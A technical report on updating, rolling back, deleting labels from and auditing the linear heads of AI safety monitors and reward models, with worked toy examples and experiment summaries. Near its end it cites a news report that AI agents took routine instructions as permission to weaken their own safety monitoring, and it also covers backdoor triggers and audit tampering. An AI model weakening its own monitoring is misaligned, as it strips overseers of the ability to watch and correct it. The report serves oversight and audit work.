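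Su and Zhang obtained a usable bound on the probability of forgetting. It covers a fact only if the first-order coefficients change by less than the fact's distance from the danger zone, and it held in all 112 conditions they tested. They had to run repeated trial trainings to compute it, and the total length of these trainings grows with the square of the number of steps. The bound for a linear head can be computed from only P and the label's error.

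Jin and Ren used past updates to learn to forecast forgetting. They corrected language models' mistakes one at a time and recorded which previously correct answers became wrong. In one case, correcting a question about public relations made FLAN-T5 give the wrong answer on whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. A simplified kernel learned from these records worked reasonably well on BART0 but failed on FLAN-T5. A less interpretable classifier, based on the similarity of learned representations, did better.

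Some examples are also forgotten more easily than others, regardless of the update. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a language model forgot more on examples that its base version had predicted less well. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) used a short training run on frozen features to predict which images a classifier would forget in a separate run, but the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.43. These measures could help a developer choose which cases to test, but they predict forgetting too weakly to replace testing.

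### How often updates break correct answers

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Label C caused two in the toy example. Published measurements cover language models, text and image classifiers, and search systems, but not monitors, so the rates below don't carry over directly. The measurements do show that an update can break many correct answers while improving average accuracy.

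*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases of open language models. Its main results cover five pairs: Qwen2 and 2.5, Qwen2.5 and 3, Llama-3 and 3.1, Mistral v0.2 and v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 and 2. Sheng and Lu analysed a sixth pair, Llama-2 and 3, separately because the newer model was so much stronger. The table gives the range across the five main pairs, with flips as a share of the answers the old model got right. The last column shows how well the new model's low confidence identifies the flips among those answers.

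| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flips (%) | AUC of new model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3 | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2 | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6 | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2 | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval (code) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4 | 0.42–0.80 |
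| MBPP (code) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0 | 0.62–0.79 |

Some of the multiple-choice flips probably reflect lucky guesses by the old model, especially on GPQA, where accuracy was close to chance.

Sheng and Lu also tested signals that compare the two versions, such as how much less probability the old model assigns to the new model's answer. On MATH, this signal clearly improved on confidence for three of the five pairs. Comparisons between versions also helped most often on code, but no signal was best for every task and update. Confidence was much less useful when the developer didn't know which old answers had been right. In that case, its AUC on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

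In one trial, a fallback system sent the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. Only one of the three reported cases showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small set of coding problems.

All these signals require running the new model, and most require running the old one too. For a frozen-feature monitor, the developer already has both scores for every stored case and doesn't need to estimate which scores changed. Deciding whether a change is an improvement still requires a correct label.

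Search systems show the same pattern. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, replaced a keyword search method with each of three neural methods on three collections of questions. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall. But when each system could return only one passage, the replacements failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the questions where the keyword method had succeeded.

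### Reducing negative flips

Retraining only the last layer doesn't prevent flips. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, retrained the classifier layer of a pre-trained image network after doubling the number of classes. Ordinary training produced negative flips on 7.08% of test images.

The paper's method lowered the share of images with flips to 3.26%, with almost the same overall error (19.51% instead of 19.60%). During training, it adds a constant to the scores of the new classes, so the score for an old class has to be higher by a larger margin, and it removes the constant before use. It also applies distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the outputs of reference models, here the old model and a separately trained new one. This distillation puts extra weight on examples that the reference model gets right. Several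 versions that imitated only the old model left flips on 6.58% to 6.88% of images.

Weight interpolation is simpler. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, averaged the old and new weights:

θ = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new

Interpolation was tested on text classifiers that received more training data. On requests to a virtual assistant, retraining from the original pre-trained model raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4% but caused negative flips on 3.3% of test cases. Starting from the old classifier and then interpolating gave the same accuracy but reduced negative flips to 1.4%. Distillation did about as well, with 1.5%. An advantage of interpolation is that the developer can choose α after training.

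Averaging the old and new weights is particularly convenient for a linear head, because it averages every score in the same proportion. The developer can calculate the exact α at which each stored case crosses the threshold. In the toy example, keeping 70% of the old head gives the attack a score of 0.355 and the authorised test 0.29, so both are on the correct side of the 0.3 threshold again. However, the head also learns less from label C, which is a drawback if the label was correct.

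A developer can also forbid particular flips. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), earlier researchers wrote this as a constrained optimisation problem for whole networks, then relaxed it into training with distillation. A linear head doesn't need the relaxation, because requiring a known attack to stay above the threshold is a linear condition on w. Least squares with such conditions still has a single best solution, provided some head satisfies them all. An ordinary solver can find it, but the ridge formula no longer applies.

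### Unseen inputs and later policies

The release check covers only inputs like those in the archive. For any other input, the score can change by at most the length of its feature vector times the length of w′ − w. In the toy example, this bound is 0.47 for any feature vector of length 1. The bound doesn't limit how wrong the old score already was. A large qᵀPq can indicate that an input is unlike the training data, but only once the input has arrived. A new kind of attack may also have features that closely resemble those of harmless traffic, in which case qᵀPq stays small.

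The developer can compute a reward head's new score for every stored answer, but a policy trained on those scores will produce answers that differ from the stored ones. A common training objective is the reward minus β times the policy's divergence from its starting point. At the optimum, raising one answer's reward by r relative to the alternatives multiplies its odds by e^(r/β). With β = 0.1, an increase of 0.45 multiplies the odds by about 90.

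Real training rarely reaches that optimum, and the policy may find high-scoring answers that nobody has stored. The developer has to train a policy on the new reward and test it to learn how it will behave.

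## Rolling back an update or removing one bad batch

The release check won't catch every mistake, so a developer sometimes has to undo an update after release. Restoring a saved version is easy whether the head was updated by formula or by gradient descent, but the two methods differ when the developer wants to remove one bad batch and keep the later ones.

### Restoring an earlier version

To bring back Sunday's monitor, the developer loads Sunday's file, which should hold the weights, the threshold and whatever the next update needs. A closed-form update needs S and G, or P. Gradient training with the Adam optimiser needs two running averages for every trainable weight. If the developer restores Sunday's weights but keeps Friday's P, new labels will move the head too little in directions that only the discarded labels covered.

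### Subtracting a batch

Now take the contractor who misread the policy on Monday, with good labels following from Tuesday to Friday. To remove one of Monday's examples from a ridge head, the developer subtracts xxᵀ from S and xy from G, then solves again. RLS has a matching shortcut, called a downdate. The Sherman-Morrison identity with the sign reversed gives the matrix after the deletion:

P′ = P + (PxxᵀP) / (1 − xᵀPx)

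The new weights have to satisfy (P⁻¹ − xxᵀ)w′ = G − xy. Since P⁻¹w = G, the right-hand side equals (P⁻¹ − xxᵀ)w − x(y − w·x). Multiplying by P′ gives

w′ = w − Px(y − w·x) / (1 − xᵀPx)

The formula works only if xᵀPx is less than 1. For a whole batch, with one example's features in each row of a matrix U, every eigenvalue of UPUᵀ must be less than 1 (Quan, Wu and Montana, 2026, *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*). Without forgetting, xᵀPx is always less than 1 for an example that is in the data, because including the example changes xᵀPx from some value a to a/(1 + a).

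In the toy example, the head after labels A, B and C was (0.25, 0.25). Suppose the customer whose conversation produced label A asks for its deletion. Label A has x = (1, 0) and y = 1, so the current error is 0.75, Px is (0.375, −0.125) and 1 − xᵀPx is 0.625. The new head is

w′ = (0.25, 0.25) − 0.75 × (0.6, −0.2) = (−0.2, 0.4)

Fitting B and C from scratch gives the same head. The table compares this with Widrow and Hoff's gradient rule, again with a step size of 0.5.

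| Method | Head after A, B and C | After subtracting A's contribution | Head trained on B and C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | (0.25, 0.25) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Single gradient steps | (0.25, 0.375) | (−0.25, 0.375) | (0, 0.5) |

Subtracting A's gradient step fails because A also affected the later steps.

The deletion also lowers the attack's score from 0.25 to −0.2, because A was the only label marking exploit code as harmful. A deletion needs the same release check as any other update. It can move scores further than adding a label does, because the denominator 1 − xᵀPx approaches zero for an example with high leverage.

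If the developer knows the right label, correcting the old one is usually better than deleting it. P stays the same, and the weights change by Px times the change in the label. Changing A from harmful to harmless would give weights of (−0.125, 0.375).

The condition on xᵀPx does not reliably catch clerical errors. If the developer deletes A twice by mistake, the second deletion passes because xᵀPx is then 0.6, and the head becomes (−2, 1). Only a third deletion fails. The developer therefore needs a list of the labels currently in the totals.

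### What the developer has to keep

Computing a deletion requires more information than the deployed weights and the bad example. Suppose a probe has one feature, γ = 1 and a weight of 0.5, and the developer wants to delete a harmful example with x = 1. The weight should become 0 if that was the only example, but 4/9 if it was one of nine examples with x = 1, five of them harmful. *One-Step Curvature Probes Miss the Fitting Operator* (2026) proves a general version of this and shows that the missing information is the matrix S + γI. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that being able to delete any single example exactly requires storing on the order of d² numbers for d features, so a developer who compresses S to save memory gives up exact deletion.

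The developer also needs the deleted examples' features, exactly as they were when they were added to the totals. Forty examples with 4,096 features each take 1.3 MB in double precision. Recomputing the features later works only if the network gives identical outputs each time.

Exact deletion is still possible with a fixed forgetting factor λ, provided the developer recorded when each label arrived. A label that arrived m steps ago contributes λᵐxxᵀ to S and λᵐxy to G, so the developer subtracts those amounts. *Local and Global Recursive Ridge Regression for Online Residual Correction* (2026), which corrects the errors of frozen forecasting models, uses a fixed forgetting factor with a constant penalty, so its totals allow this kind of deletion. If λ is applied once per label, the bad label also caused every older label to be discounted one extra time, and it is ambiguous whether deletion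 should undo that. Applying λ once per day avoids the problem.

With other forms of forgetting, the developer can't simply subtract the bad label. If a rule chooses λ from the data, or discounts only the directions that new data cover, the bad label may have changed how much the head forgot afterwards. Resetting P breaks its link to the earlier labels. If the developer resets P to I and then tries to delete an older example with x = (1, 0), the formula divides by zero. Exponential resetting follows a fixed schedule, but subtraction still fails because each step pulls the head towards its current weights, which the bad label has already shifted. In all these cases, the developer has to restore a state from before the bad label and replay the later labels.

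### How exact the deletion is in practice

Quan and colleagues tested deletion in a federated setting, where 100 clients keep their own data and send only totals to a server. The heads used 768 frozen features, and the four datasets were two sets of photographs, one of handwritten characters and one of tweets. One variant solved for the head again from S and G, and the other updated the inverse. Both came within 0.04 points of the accuracy of a ridge head trained on all the data in one place.

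Numerical precision mattered much more than the choice of variant. On the handwritten characters, the weights differed from the centrally trained ones by about one part in a billion when the server worked in double precision. In single precision, the relative difference was about 5 × 10⁻³ for solving again and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for updating the inverse. These gaps came from adding up the totals, before any deletion. Solving from S and G is the safer method only if the totals are in double precision.

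Quan and colleagues then made 200 single deletions on one of the photograph datasets, and in a further test added the points back. The heads stayed close to the central solution throughout. Deletion was far faster than with federated methods that retrain by gradient descent, but this is weak evidence of how much time a developer who holds all the labels in one place would save. When the researchers deleted 20% of the data at once, computing the totals took about 6 of the 45 seconds, and most of the rest was spent coordinating clients.

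Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a case closer to an ordinary monitor's, deleting 1,000 images one at a time from ridge heads on six sets of features, in double precision. After the last deletion, solving from the totals gave weights within 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a retrained head's and identical test predictions. Updating the inverse 1,000 times in a row gave weights at most 9.6 times as far from the retrained head's. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, checked the same downdate on two text-classification tasks and found errors of about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹³.

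These tests mostly deleted random examples, which are easier to delete accurately. Suppose γ is 10⁻⁶ and a feature vector of length 1 is the only example in its direction. Then 1 − xᵀPx is about 10⁻⁶, and computing it loses about six significant digits. That leaves about ten digits in double precision but only about one in single precision. The only labelled example of a rare harm is therefore the hardest one to delete accurately. Quan and colleagues recommend solving again from the totals at regular intervals and whenever the matrix in the downdate is close to singular.

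The time saved is small in absolute terms. With 45,000 images and about 1,500 features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues retrained the ridge head from scratch in 0.34 seconds. Solving from updated totals was 57 times faster, and updating the inverse was 158 times faster. For a head of this size, the more useful advantage is that deletion needs only the bad batch's features, while retraining needs the features of all the remaining data.

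A developer who picks the penalty γ by testing candidates on held-out data must choose again after a deletion. In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the best penalty usually beat the next best by a single validation example. They worked out which choices a deletion could affect and rechecked only those. The result matched a full rerun for all 2,400 deletion requests.

### Exact deletion from a nonlinear model

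Tavory and colleagues extend deletion by subtraction to a nonlinear predictor. They train a small base model on 0.5% of the data and freeze it. A frozen quantiser sorts inputs into cells of similar examples. Each cell stores the sum and count of the base model's errors on its inputs, and the average error corrects predictions for new inputs in that cell. The predictor is nonlinear because different cells get different corrections. Several layers of cells refine one another, and the method stores counts of how they overlap so that subtraction stays exact.

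On the same frozen text features, this method scored 89.9% on news topics and 85.4% on film reviews, compared with 89.5% and 83.7% for ridge regression. The difference on film reviews was not statistically significant. The method did much worse with many classes, trailing an ensemble of separately trained models by 15.6 points on ImageNet, but a monitor usually has only two classes.

The quantiser has to stay frozen because a batch's influence can't be subtracted from it. When Tavory and colleagues removed 100 of 162,770 images and retrained it, every remaining image got a different code. In the more accurate version, the quantiser is trained on all the inputs but none of the labels, so subtracting an example removes the influence of its label but not of its input. This is enough if a contractor misread the policy and only the labels are wrong. If any deleted example is in the 0.5% of the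 data used to train the base model, the developer has to rebuild the whole predictor.

### The gradient options

A developer who trains only the head by gradient descent can delete the batch and refit on the stored features. Removing the batch is harder when training has changed the network that produces those features.

**Replay** goes back to a checkpoint from before the bad batch and repeats the later training without it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, did this exactly for language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The original run recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. The replay kept every batch in its place but gave the deleted examples zero weight. When a random 5% of the examples were deleted, all 2.8 billion parameters matched those of a separate run of the same plan, bit for bit. Both runs needed the same software and type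 of hardware.

Packing the remaining examples into new batches gave a different model, so for gradient training "the model without Monday's labels" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies the procedure. Replay also takes a lot of computation if the bad examples are spread out. If forty bad labels are at random positions in a single pass through the data, the earliest comes on average 1/41 of the way through the run, and the developer has to repeat almost all of it. Replay takes less computation for a batch that arrived on one day, if the developer trained on the labels in order of arrival.

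**Sharded training** limits how much of a system a bad example can affect. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) introduced a method called SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model for that example's shard, starting from the last checkpoint saved before the example was used. With 20 shards, this made retraining 4.63 times faster on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on one of house numbers, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On ImageNet, retraining was only 1.36 times faster and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from a pre-trained network recovered most of the lost accuracy.

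Forty bad labels placed at random would fall in about 17 of 20 shards. *IDSISA* (2026) is designed to concentrate likely deletions in a few shards, but its deletion times ranged from 6.7% shorter to 6.4% longer than SISA's. A developer of an oversight model could more simply keep each contractor's or each day's labels in one shard. Sharding has little benefit for a ridge head on frozen features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that each deletion took roughly 3 to 13 times as long with sharding as with a single head.

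**Certified removal** approximates the deletion and bounds the error. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) take one Newton step on the loss without the deleted example in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. For least squares, this step is exact and equals the downdate. For logistic loss, it leaves a small error because the curvature depends on the weights. In the toy example, the logistic head for labels A and B was (0.069, −0.414). Deleting B with one Newton step gives (0.400, 0), and the exact answer is (0.401, 0).

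Even a tiny error could reveal something about the deleted example, so Guo and colleagues add a random term to the training loss to hide the error. This guarantees that any set of possible models is at most e^ε times more or less likely than if the example had never been in the training data. The error bound grows with each removal, and the developer has to retrain once it exceeds what the random term can hide. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran 1,000 removals this way, with ε = 1 for each class, and never had to retrain. Accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 96.2% for a ridge head with exact deletion.

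A developer who only wants to undo bad labels doesn't need this noise and can take a second Newton step instead. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights p, the error shrinks like p^(−0.5) after one step and p^(−1.5) after two. But recomputing the curvature requires the remaining examples' features, and a developer who has those can refit the head instead.

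Many faster methods for whole networks come with no guarantee, and testing the outputs can't provide one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model there is another with identical outputs that still holds everything the original network learned. They also planted three kinds of backdoor in an image network, so that a hidden trigger in an image produced a chosen answer. Editing the last layer cut the triggers' success rates to 40%, 9% and 15%. One training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images raised them back to 97%, 100% and 76%.

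### Bad examples that nobody has found

Exact deletion removes only the examples on the developer's list. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a small white square to 550 images of handwritten digits, 1% of the training set, and labelled them all as zeros. They fitted a ridge head to fixed random features and then deleted the poisoned images they treated as known. The square caused misclassification 0.4% of the time after all 550 images were deleted, but 88% of the time after only half were. A trigger that warped the image succeeded only 4% of the time with half deleted.

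Before deleting a suspicious batch, the developer should look for others like it. In the image network, the researchers used 45 known poisoned images to search for 405 unknown ones. They flagged the 675 images that most resembled the known ones in the network's features. This caught at least 97% of the unknown images for two triggers and 68% for the third.

### What the deletion doesn't reach

Subtracting a batch from the head does not change the feature network. If the bad labels were also used to train that network, they still influence the features. This can happen in a reward model whose developer adapted the whole network before freezing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this problem by designing image features by hand, without any training data. Deleting data then removed its influence from every weight, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 49%, compared with 98% on features from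 a pre-trained network.

A bad batch can also affect which labels are collected later. If the developer used Monday's head to choose which conversations reviewers saw on Tuesday, deleting Monday's labels doesn't change that selection. The new head exactly matches one fitted to the remaining labels, but the developer might have collected different labels with a better head on Monday.

The most important effect that remains after correcting a reward head is on the policy. The correction changes future scores, but any policy that trained on the bad scores keeps its weights. In theory, training that policy to the optimum of the corrected objective would remove the effect, since the optimum depends only on the reward and the fixed starting point. In practice, a policy that has learned to avoid a kind of answer may rarely produce one, which gives the corrected head few chances to reward it. It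 is safer to restore a policy checkpoint from before the bad update and retrain from there. The developer should also remove any training data generated by the affected policy.

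## Leaving a record that an outsider can check

After an update or a rollback, the developer may have to show a regulator, a customer or a separate safety team that the current head came from the stated labels and procedure. An auditor can check a closed-form update by recomputing the head from a short list of files, but checking a fine-tuned network requires repeating part of the training run, and the result can depend on the hardware as well as the data.

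### What the auditor needs

The record relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. The developer can publish a hash to commit to a file without showing its contents.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Feature network | Hash of the weights, the layer that supplies the features, the number format |
| Preprocessing | Tokenizer, prompt template, and which token (or average of tokens) supplies the features |
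| Examples | Features and labels, with the date each label arrived |
| Settings | γ, λ, how often λ applies and whether it also shrinks γ, how labels become numbers, any permanent totals |
| Arithmetic | Precision of the totals and of the solver |
| Result | Weights, constant, threshold, and the hash of the previous version |

For a probe such as Iris, the feature network includes every learned part in front of the linear head.

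The developer should store the features, because an auditor may not be able to recompute them exactly. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the same weights and prompt can give different outputs when the GPU type, number of GPUs or batch size changes.

### The check

The auditor adds up S and G from the stored features and labels, solves for the head and compares it with the deployed weights w. A quicker version skips the solving and computes

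r = G − (S + γI)w

The exact solution ŵ gives r = 0. For any other head w, ŵ − w = (S + γI)⁻¹r. No eigenvalue of that inverse exceeds 1/γ, so the deployed weights w are within ‖r‖/γ of the exact ones.

In the toy example, labels A and B gave S + I = [[3, 1], [1, 2]] and G = (1, 0). The correct head (0.4, −0.2) gives r = (0, 0). If the deployed head were (0.4, −0.1), r would be (−0.1, −0.2), which has a length of 0.22. The auditor would know that something was wrong and that the error in the weights was at most 0.22. (It is actually 0.1.)

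The record also has to state a tolerance, which depends on the numerical precision. The relative error from solving is roughly the rounding error of one operation times the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S + γI. If that ratio is a million, the error is about 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision but could reach several per cent in single precision. A tolerance of one part in a million would accept a head correctly computed in double precision but could reject one correctly computed in single precision.

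The tolerance is more useful when stated in terms of scores. Multiplying the weight error by the length of the longest stored feature vector gives the largest possible change in any stored score. If that change is 0.001, a discrepancy within the tolerance can only affect alarms for stored cases that score within 0.001 of the threshold.

An auditor who receives only S and G can't learn much from this check, because the developer can make r exactly zero for any head w by setting G to (S + γI)w. The auditor therefore needs either the labelled features behind the totals or totals computed by someone trustworthy.

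The features could be false too, so the auditor should run some of the original conversations through the network and compare the results with the stored features, allowing for small differences caused by hardware. The developer has to publish the hashes before learning which conversations the auditor will pick. If 40 of 10,000 examples have forged features, a random check of 100 examples has a 33% chance of including at least one forgery. Raising that chance to 90% requires checking about 560 examples.

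### The record of a gradient run

If the developer trained the head by gradient descent on frozen features, with a penalty, the auditor can use the gradient check described earlier instead of replaying the run. A fine-tuned network has no single optimum to compare it with, so the auditor has to check the training steps that produced it.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such a check for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Each checkpoint has to contain the trained weights, the optimiser's two running averages for every weight, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, the replay can diverge from the original run even if it starts from the right weights. The inputs listed in Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) also include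 the training code, the software versions down to the compiler, and the GPU model, driver and network layout.

In Xia and colleagues' system, the training company records a hash for every training step and seals the record before the auditor chooses which steps to check. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays training up to that step and compares the results bit for bit.

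They tested this on a 100-step run that trained a small adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters, after planting two false reports and one skipped update. The audit checked steps chosen at random. One step had a reported weight change of zero, but replaying it gave 0.085, so the audit rejected the run. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

Random checks can miss tampering. In a 200-step run with five bad steps, ten checks have a 23% chance of landing directly on a bad step. With a checkpoint every five steps, the replay has a 55% chance of covering at least one. Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two settings designed to catch a tampered learning rate, but lengthened them by 38% in a setting designed to catch skipped updates. They chose the number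 of checks using knowledge of the tampering that a real auditor wouldn't have.

With a ridge head, the auditor doesn't need to sample the labels, because a server can quickly add up S and G from all of them.

A tolerance is also safer for a ridge head than for one trained by gradient steps. Xia and colleagues require exact matches because a dishonest company could hide small deviations in each training step and let them add up. The ridge check compares the final head directly with all the data, so deviations can't accumulate across steps.

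### How repeatable gradient training is

Computers round after almost every addition, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. The order affects S and G too, but only one calculation follows them. In network training, every step starts from the rounded result of the last one, so small differences can grow.

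In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much separately trained models differ in behaviour. They took models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 datasets with three random seeds each, and gave each the same safety training with two further seeds, producing 150 models. For each of these, they estimated how often it failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

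Models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the post-training seed had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models pretrained on the same data with different seeds. The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed. The models from these runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset.

A base model's seed and training recipe can't replace its weights. If a developer loses the network that produced a probe's features, pretraining it again from the same seed probably won't reproduce those features.

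Fine-tuning from a fixed base is much more repeatable. A rerun with the examples in a different order should give a model that fails on largely the same prompts. But a correlation of 0.984 still allows differences on individual prompts, so an auditor couldn't use such a rerun to tell whether someone had changed forty labels. The post-training seed in this study affected only the order of the examples, while a reward model often starts with a random new head, which adds variation. The study also measured refusals, not the scores of monitors or reward models.

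Others argue that these differences are avoidable. Hatta cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which has called the irreproducibility of machine learning a myth and says that careful control of seeds and parallelism can make results reproducible. The training library PyTorch has settings that select deterministic kernels, which are GPU routines that give the same result every time on the same system. Xia and colleagues used such settings to replay 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched bit for bit. For the 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic training and record-keeping together added 13% to 50% to the running time, depending on the length of the text.

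This is consistent with the results of Chang and colleagues, who did not remove GPU nondeterminism from their same-seed reruns. But it means the developer has to turn on the deterministic settings before training starts.

The auditor also needs hardware and software that match the original system. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* page warns that results may differ between releases, platforms, and CPU and GPU runs, even with identical seeds. An auditor working several years later may struggle to find the same GPU and software.

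Donaghy and colleagues removed this restriction for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, applies a single rounding rule to combined multiplications and additions, and treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero. It computes each random number from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how a GPU divides the work. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer and check that it matches exactly. However, training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software.

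### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match doesn't show that the labels were right. The guarantee from Xia and colleagues doesn't cover poisoned data that the training company included in the sealed record. Donaghy and colleagues note that their audit doesn't remove biases, although it shows exactly which data the model learned from.

The record may also be incomplete, because a developer who drops inconvenient labels before computing S and G can still pass the check. The labelling team could prevent this by publishing its own hash of each day's labels, so the auditor can compare the two lists.

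A developer could also train many versions and release whichever one suits them. Gradient training makes this easy, because each random seed can give a different model. A ridge head has no seed, but the developer still chooses the penalty, the layer and the examples. The log should include the rejected candidates and the reason for the choice. It should also include the release check, since a reproducible update can still cause negative flips.

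Each log entry needs the labeller, the version of the policy they applied, the person who approved the update and that person's digital signature, because a hash doesn't identify who made a change or whether they had permission. Hatta proposes an append-only signed log for AI systems that modify themselves, and the same design would suit a monitor. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. The log should be kept where neither the staff nor the agents who change the monitor can edit it.

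An auditor can confirm that the weight on feature 1,812 is 0.4 without knowing what that feature responds to. The auditor also has to confirm that the checked head is the one running and that the traffic passes through it.

### What the record reveals about users

The features and totals come from people's conversations, and publishing the totals can reveal the features of a single example. If the developer publishes S before and after adding one example, the difference is xxᵀ. When one feature always equals 1, as it does for the constant b, one row of that matrix is x itself.

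Adding examples in batches only partly hides them. After a batch of 40, the change in S reveals the 40-dimensional space that contains their feature vectors, but not the individual vectors. Someone with the feature network who suspects that a particular conversation was in the batch can compute its feature vector and check whether it lies in that space. With 4,096 features, an unrelated conversation's vector almost never would. Once a batch has more than about 4,096 examples, their vectors usually span all 4,096 dimensions, and the test stops working.

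When a user asks for an example to be deleted, subtracting it from S removes it from the current head, but anyone with the old and new totals can recover it by comparing them. The developer also has to delete or correct the archived totals and the stored features. After that, an auditor can still check the current head but not the heads from before the deletion.

Checking a fine-tuned network exposes more to the auditor than checking a linear head. In Xia and colleagues' system, the auditor sees the model, the checkpoints and the training batches. For a linear head, the auditor can do most of the check with features alone and ask for the text of only a small sample. Cryptographic proofs could reduce this exposure by verifying a calculation without revealing the data. Xia and colleagues cite two such systems for fine-tuning, though generating the proofs takes extra computation. A ridge update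 involves far less arithmetic than a training run, so it should be easier to prove correct.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, keeps data protection law in force for personal data that companies process to meet their duties under the Act. Companies in the European Union therefore can't assume that an audit duty overrides privacy law.

### Changes specified in advance

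Some laws let a company describe future updates once, before release, instead of seeking a new assessment for each one. The main examples are the US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans and Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act. Neither covers oversight models in general.

The FDA scheme is for makers of medical devices that use AI. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The document is guidance, so its recommendations are not binding.

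Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system requires the provider to complete a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements. Article 43(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider specified those changes at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

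| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act, Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it concerns | Makers of AI-enabled medical devices seeking US authorisation | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU |
| When they specify the changes | In the marketing submission | At the first conformity assessment |
| What they avoid | A new marketing submission for each planned change | A new conformity assessment for each planned change |
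| Status in December 2026 | Final guidance, issued in August 2025 | High-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The July amendment left Article 43(4) unchanged but postponed the requirements that a conformity assessment checks. They now apply from 2027 for listed uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

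A head that software recomputes every night from new labels would probably count as continuing to learn, which the Act's Recital 128 describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Updates that staff make by hand may not count. A planned manual update could still avoid a new assessment, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment.

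The EU rule could cover a monitor that is part of a high-risk system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. A monitor that screens a general-purpose chatbot for cyberattacks isn't high-risk under the Act just because it does monitoring, and it isn't a medical device. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European think tank CERRE, includes reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds among the changes that may alter a system's risk. Another company that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

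Neither scheme requires a closed-form update or a bit-for-bit replay, but a closed form makes the plan easier to write precisely. The developer can specify the network, the formula and the settings in advance and set a limit, for example that no update may lower the score of a stored attack by more than 0.1. A plan for fine-tuning can set the same limit, but the developer has to train and test the network to find out whether an update meets it.

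A planned update can still cause problems in other systems that use the updated system's output. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. An approved update makes the first system more accurate, but the second was tested with the old scores and may now perform worse. The same could happen if a developer updates a monitor's head and another team's software still uses a cutoff chosen for the old scores.

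## When the overseen model changes and the features move

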